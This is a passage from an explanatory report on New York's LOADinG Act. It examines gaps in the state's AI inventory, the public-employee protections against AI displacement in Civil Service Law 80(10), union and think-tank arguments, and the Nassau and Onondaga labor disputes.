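Zou describes the inventory as a product of the 2024 ITS policy. This is partly right, since agencies began reporting in March 2025, before section 103-e took effect. But by the time ITS published the results, the statute also required an inventory. This matters because ITS can narrow its own policy but cannot narrow the statute in the same way. In June 2026, it changed the policy's reporting rule from "state entities" to "state agencies" without clarifying whether the MTA had to report. An agency that section 103-e covers must report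 even if the policy does not require it to.

The first amendment to the LOADinG Act created both the state AI inventory and the power to withhold parts of it. Zou also traces that power to the version Hochul signed in late 2024, but that version had no inventory.

### What New York Focus found missing

Zou compared the inventory with AI programs already public through contract records, agencies' own publicity and earlier reports, then asked the agencies about the gaps. This method can show that the inventory is incomplete, but not how many systems are missing, because it finds only programs that someone has already disclosed.

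| Missing from the inventory | Reply to New York Focus |
|---|---|
| DMV facial recognition, in use since 2010 to detect fraud | None |
| State Police use of Dataminr | Used "for notifications only, not for criminal investigations" |
| Software that a subcontractor of the Office of Children and Family Services uses to monitor and train caseworkers | None |
| Chatbots at seven county social services departments | Onondaga County did not take part in 2025 but plans to in the next round; the other six did not reply |
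| Any system from the Division of Criminal Justice Services | ITS determined that the division used nothing that met the state's definition of AI |

The Division of Criminal Justice Services also funds local police technology, including AI license plate readers. Data from these devices feeds into intelligence hubs that the division maintains. The division told Zou that it does not track or evaluate the AI that grant recipients use.

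### Why the inventory is so short

In February 2026, ITS director Dru Rai told a budget hearing that the inventory's count of 19 systems seemed low. He guessed that agencies had withheld some systems for safety or privacy reasons, but wasn't sure. ITS's guidelines allow agencies to request this, which could explain why the inventory lists no State Police systems. Neither the police nor ITS would say whether the police had submitted any. If ITS published the number of withheld systems, readers could tell how much withholding contributes to the low count, and criminals would learn little from the number alone.

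The definition explains some of the other omissions. Section 103-e covers "state agency" systems, so it doesn't require a county to report its chatbot or a local police department to report its plate readers. It is less clear whether the section covers systems used by contractors. The 2024 Act's one-time report covered agencies that used a system "directly or indirectly", which would probably have included the caseworker software, but section 103-e has no such wording.

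Section 103-e covers computer vision, and facial recognition that flags people for fraud plainly affects their rights, so a narrow definition can't explain why the DMV's software is missing from the inventory. The DMV may have decided that the software isn't AI, as it had before the comptroller's 2025 audit, or ITS may have withheld the entry for security reasons.

Mistakes like this can go uncorrected because agencies report on themselves. According to a disclaimer published with the inventory, ITS has not "independently validated" the entries. Yet section 103-e entitles ITS to any information it needs from any state agency, and it could search the state's contract records as Zou did. The auditors had predicted that the inventory would not capture "all AI use cases".

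The instructions may have made the inventory less complete. An accompanying note says the inventory excludes "back-office or purely internal AI tools". Clara Langevin, an AI policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told Zou that agencies could disagree about what this covers. She said seemingly routine internal tools, such as those that flag cases for investigation or help triage child welfare cases, could reasonably be said to affect the public. The statute supports her view, since its test is whether a tool influences decisions about people, not whether the public uses it. An agency that treats every staff tool as "internal" would leave out some of the most important systems.

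Other governments' AI inventories have had mixed results. California reported that none of its agencies used high-risk AI in 2025, despite public controversies over several programs. Langevin considers the federal inventory more successful because agencies must determine whether a system could harm people's rights, privacy, health or safety, and because their reports go through several stages of review.

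ITS spokesperson Scott Reif told Zou that the office had given agencies more documentation and training to improve their reporting. He did not give details, or say how many agencies had submitted systems or which had to take part. The next inventory is due on 30 December 2026, as are the first local lists of employment tools.

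## Protections for public employees

The employee protections are the part of the 2024 Act that lasted. The main version is now in section 80(10) of the Civil Service Law, New York's general statute on public employment.

### What the clauses protect

Under the text that the second amendment put in place, printed by the New York State Senate, the use of an AI system must not:

- affect existing rights under an existing union contract, or bargaining relationships between unions and employers
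- result in "discharge, displacement or loss of position", including a cut in non-overtime hours, wages or benefits
- transfer duties that employees currently perform to an AI system
- alter existing employees' terms of employment, civil service status or membership of a bargaining unit (the group of workers a union represents)

The clause on union contracts adds the least, since a contract already binds the employer that signed it, but its protection of bargaining relationships could matter when jobs change. If a county reassigned its benefits clerks to supervise an AI system, it could not cite the new software as a reason to stop dealing with their union.

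Because the ban on displacement covers partial losses, an agency can't respond to a new system by putting full-time staff on four-day weeks. The ban doesn't cover lost overtime hours. A union could argue that lost overtime pay is still a cut in "wages", but that reading would leave the word "non-overtime" with almost no effect. The ban also applies only if the AI system causes the loss. A department that buys a system and cuts staff in the same year, when money is short, will attribute the cuts to the budget, and the text has no test for deciding between the two causes.

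The ban on transferring duties is the broadest clause, because it applies even if everyone keeps their job, hours and pay. No version of the law has defined "duties and functions". A caseworker's duty could be deciding a claim, or each step involved, such as reading payslips and writing to the applicant. If each step counts as a duty, an agency can transfer very little to an AI system.

The clause on civil service status covers things like permanent appointment and seniority, which determines who is laid off first. It overlaps heavily with the other clauses. The word "existing" makes it unclear whether the clause protects someone hired after the AI system was introduced.

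### The bar on future duties

Section 402(3) of the 2024 Act, in the New York State Senate's final print, also prohibited the "transfer of future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees". If the state created a new heating grant in 2027, for example, that wording would have barred the agency from giving the job of checking applications to software from the start, because caseworkers ordinarily do that kind of work, even though none would yet be doing it for the new grant. The current text probably allows the agency to use software this way.

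The first amendment to the act, printed by the New York State Assembly, deleted this bar in February 2025, before it took effect. The Manhattan Institute calls the bar the most sweeping of the protections and sees no obvious precedent for it in American public-sector labor law. The deletion gives agencies a reason to automate new programs from the start, since a task probably becomes an existing duty once staff take it on.

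### Which employers, and until when

The first amendment also moved the remaining clauses from the State Technology Law to section 80, which otherwise sets the order of layoffs in state and local government. The move gave the clauses an expiry date, which the 2024 Act did not have.

| Employer | Current location of the clauses | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies and public authorities | Civil Service Law 80(10) | 1 July 2028 |
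| Counties, cities, towns, villages and special districts | Civil Service Law 80(10) | 1 July 2028 |
| School districts | Civil Service Law 80(10) and four sections of the Education Law | 1 July 2028 |
| Boards of cooperative educational services (BOCES), which run shared programs for school districts | Civil Service Law 80(10) and two sections of the Education Law | 1 July 2028 for 80(10) |
| SUNY, CUNY and community colleges | One section of the Education Law each | Probably 1 July 2028 |

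The expansion act first extended the clauses to schools and public universities, but its drafters copied the state wording too closely. The school clauses in the New York State Senate's print banned the transfer of duties performed by "employees of the state or any agency or public authority thereof", which, read literally, did not protect a teacher's duties. The second amendment changed the wording to "school district" and added local government to section 80(10). Municipal governments and school districts outside New York City employed 452,298 full-time workers in 2022, according to the Manhattan Institute.

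Section 80(10) has no exception for the legislature or the courts, so it probably protects court clerks, who are state employees. It does not protect the staff of private contractors.

The new clauses for SUNY, CUNY, the community colleges and BOCES probably expire on 1 July 2028, but the text is ambiguous. The second amendment set that end date for the expansion act and added these clauses without one. They take effect "in the same manner" as the expansion act. This most likely means they also end with it, and the Manhattan Institute reads them that way. A university union could argue in 2028 that the phrase covers only how the clauses begin.

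### How a change of term narrowed the protection

The first amendment to the LOADinG Act limited the employee-protection clauses to AI systems, as defined for the state inventory, so they no longer cover software that follows fixed rules, or tools that don't affect the public.

A test of public impact makes sense for an inventory meant to inform the public, but it is a poor fit for job protection because workers can also lose their jobs to internal tools. Section 80(10) would probably not apply, for example, if a state agency used a chatbot to replace the technicians who reset its employees' passwords. *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a leaflet from the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), tells members that "the use of AI cannot result in the displacement of employees", but the statute's protection is narrower.

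The expansion act briefly restored the wider coverage by adding "automated decision-making tools" to the clauses. That wording still appears in the New York State Senate's *Suspension or demotion upon the abolition or reduction of positions* (2025), the official text of section 80 as published on 26 December 2025. The added wording almost certainly never protected anyone, because the definition it relied on was not due to take effect for another year and the second amendment removed the phrase from the day the expansion act took effect.

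### A form checker and a letter writer

Suppose clerks at a state licensing office check renewal forms. The office buys a program that confirms every box has an answer and the fee is right, then returns incomplete forms. The 2024 Act would have covered this program, so the office could not have transferred the clerks' work to it.

The current definition of an AI system excludes the program because it is a rule-based system with predefined triggers. The office could therefore give the program all of the clerks' work and dismiss them without breaching section 80(10). The ordinary rules on seniority in layoffs would still apply, as would any protection in the clerks' contract, and their union could demand bargaining. If the vendor later added a model that judged whether a scanned license was genuine, that model would probably count as an AI system.

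Suppose a county has twenty caseworkers who each spend ten hours a week writing letters about benefits. A language model starts drafting the letters, and each caseworker needs only two hours a week to correct and approve them. This frees 160 hours a week, the equivalent of four full-time jobs.

Whether the model meets the definition of an AI system depends on what it drafts. If it reads the file and proposes approving or denying the claim, it meaningfully influences a decision about benefits, even if a caseworker signs off. If the caseworker has already decided and the model only explains the decision, the county has a better argument that the definition doesn't apply. Even then, someone could lose their benefits if the letter gives the wrong appeal deadline.

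If the model is an AI system, the county can't use the savings to dismiss four caseworkers or cut everyone's week to 32 hours. Using the time saved to clear a backlog wouldn't displace anyone, but the ban on transferring duties might still prohibit it. The text would support an argument by the union that drafting letters was a quarter of the job and the model now does it, but also an argument by the county that the duty is to send a correct letter, which the caseworker still does.

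The county could avoid the question by using templates that fill in a name and an amount, because those follow fixed rules. So the law gives employers more freedom to replace staff with older automation than to help staff with a language model.

### The unions' case

PEF, the union of state professional staff, helped draft the 2024 Act, according to *PEF priorities yield legislation to address bullying, AI, disability, and more* (Walker, 2024), an article in the union's own magazine. PEF's president, Wayne Spence, also testified on AI. The Professional Staff Congress (PSC), which represents faculty and professional staff at CUNY, worked with NYSUT and lawmakers on the later amendments, according to *Protecting CUNY jobs from AI* (Paul), an article in the PSC's newspaper.

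The unions' case is partly about jobs. CSEA's *This Year in Albany 2025* (2025) supported the expansion act as protection against layoffs and cuts in hours or salary. New York City's labor council asked supporters to write to Hochul in favor of the 2024 Act. In the council's appeal in *Take Action*, Whalen wrote that AI "must not reduce or eliminate jobs". The unions did not oppose the technology outright. When Hochul signed the 2024 Act, Mario Cilento of the New York State AFL-CIO acknowledged that AI could make work more efficient, and PEF (2024) praised her for balancing its promise against the role of public employees. Spence was blunter at a union summit in June 2026, saying that AI "must not come at the price of union jobs", according to PEF (2026).

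The unions also argued that people make better decisions than software, or at least more accountable ones. NYSUT wrote in support of the expansion act that human judgment must take precedence in decisions that could alter someone's life. This argument supports human review, which the law no longer requires. The labor clauses protect a caseworker's duties whether or not the caseworker decides better than a model would, and they do nothing for an applicant whose claim no employee handled. NYSUT also wrote in its memo that the February 2025 law had required human review, but that law had repealed the requirement.

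The PSC union surveyed CUNY's higher education officers, who are administrative and professional staff, and received about 450 replies. Paul reports that 21% said AI tools were already part of their duties and 45% feared that they or their colleagues could lose their jobs because of AI. Worried staff may have been more likely to reply, so the 45% figure is probably too high for the whole group.

The amended law requires CUNY to list only its employment tools, and only "to the extent feasible". PSC president James Davis overstated the requirement when he said CUNY must track and publicly report its uses of AI.

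### The critics' case

The two main critics are advocacy organizations that favor leaner government. The Empire Center, a think tank in Albany, attacked the 2024 Act days after Hochul signed it. The Manhattan Institute published a longer critique of the amended law in 2026. The two are not fully independent, because the Manhattan Institute cites an early assessment by Ken Girardin, who was then an analyst at the Empire Center and now works at the Manhattan Institute.

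The Empire Center noted that New York employed about 43,400 office and clerical workers in 1988 and about 14,700 in 2023, a fall of two thirds. Over the past decade, automated tolling replaced about 2,000 toll collectors, which the center says also improved air quality, safety and travel times. The center thought the Act would prevent similar changes in the future. It also called the unions' concerns about ethics and accuracy a pretext, and quoted a PEF officer who told lawmakers, "We need to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI systems."

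The clerical figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because word processing and email probably account for much of the decline, and the 2024 Act largely excluded such tools. Tolling is a better example because the 2024 Act would have covered software that bills drivers by fixed rules, while the current law probably wouldn't. However, the cameras that read license plates use computer vision and might qualify as AI. The charge of pretext is hard to prove from one quotation, since someone can want to save jobs and also distrust the software.

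The Manhattan Institute focuses on the ban on transferring duties. It cites research in which an AI assistant raised customer-support agents' productivity by 14% on average, and a British trial in which 20,000 civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. It argues that governments get such gains by moving routine work from people to software, and that New York forbids this even when nobody loses pay, a reading of the clause that the text supports.

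But the institute overstates the law's effect when it says the law prevents "almost any productivity improvements" through AI. The clauses don't cover internal tools or fixed rules, and a civil servant who uses an assistant to search documents has not clearly transferred a duty. The British savings came from such an assistant. New York plans to give its AI Pro assistant to its whole workforce, so the law has hardly stopped adoption.

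The institute and the unions also disagree about retirements, and each side's reading goes against its own interests. The institute says the ban on transferring duties prevents an agency from automating work as people leave. Union sources told Paul that public employers could still shrink their workforce through attrition. The text fits the unions' reading if everyone who did a task has left, since no employee then "currently" performs it. The institute's reading is stronger if, for example, one of ten clerks retires and the other nine still do the task.

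The institute's best point is that undefined words in the law may lead cautious managers to avoid useful projects. A manager who guesses wrong about a word's meaning faces a legal dispute, while the benefits of a successful project go mostly to the public. This is plausible, but the institute doesn't name an agency that has dropped a project for this reason.

### The disputes in Nassau and Onondaga

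A dispute in Nassau County did not arise under the law but shows what it might cover. On 26 September 2025, CSEA filed a charge against the district attorney's office with the Public Employment Relations Board (PERB), the state agency that decides disputes between public employers and unions. Long Island Press (2025) reported that the charge accused the office of using AI to undercut overtime pay.

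For ten years, CSEA members had uploaded police records, court outcomes and evidence paperwork, usually at night and often on overtime. According to Newsday, the union alleged in its complaint that "a robotic process" from the company SVAM now did this work and that the office had not negotiated the change. The union asked for an order halting the change and for the lost wages. It called the bots a "blatant violation" of its contract, but conceded in the complaint that the contract did not expressly prohibit the system.

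The charge relied on the contract and the duty to bargain. In September 2025, section 80(10) banned only the transfer of duties performed by state employees, so it did not protect the work of a county's clerks. It is doubtful that a similar charge filed today could also rely on the statute, although the Manhattan Institute says it could. The ban on displacement does not cover overtime hours, and a bot that copies records from one system to another may be basic automation. The union would have to show that the software made predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting the public.

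A case from Onondaga County fits the law much better. In October 2026 CSEA sued on behalf of the county's dispatchers (Police1, *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls*, 2026). The union says state law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI software, which closely matches the LOADinG Act's ban on transferring duties. It wants the court to stop the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls (*Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*, 2026). This may be the first formal dispute under the law, since the Manhattan Institute had found none when it published its critique.

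Software that talks with callers uses language processing, which is part of the definition of an AI system. The definition also mentions "the functioning of emergency services". The county could argue that non-emergency calls are a separate service, but someone has to recognize when a caller has mistaken an emergency for a non-emergency. If dispatchers used to answer these calls, the union doesn't need to show that any of them lost a job or any pay.

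### How unions can enforce the clauses

Section 80(10) sets no penalty and does not assign anyone to enforce it. A union can file a grievance if the employer has also broken the contract, go to court as CSEA did in Onondaga, or file a charge with PERB. The Manhattan Institute expects most challenges to go to PERB. But PERB rules on "improper practices" such as refusing to bargain, and a breach of section 80(10) is not automatically one of them. A union would probably also have to show that the employer failed to bargain.

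When a union needs a quick order, the rules published by the New York State Senate give the Public Employment Relations Board ten days to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe that an improper practice occurred and whether waiting would cause irreparable harm. If it finds both, the board must either ask a court for an injunction or let the union ask. Lost pay alone may not qualify as irreparable harm, because an employer can repay it later.

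Ordinary cases take far longer. In November 2023 PERB found that the state court system had failed to bargain over its COVID-19 testing and vaccine rules. The court system challenged the finding and lost in June 2024, then lost again on appeal in 2026, in a decision published by the New York Courts. An AI dispute that began in late 2026 and took as long could continue past 1 July 2028, when section 80(10) expires. Employees might still recover pay lost before then, but a court would have little basis for keeping the software switched off afterward unless the legislature renewed the clause.
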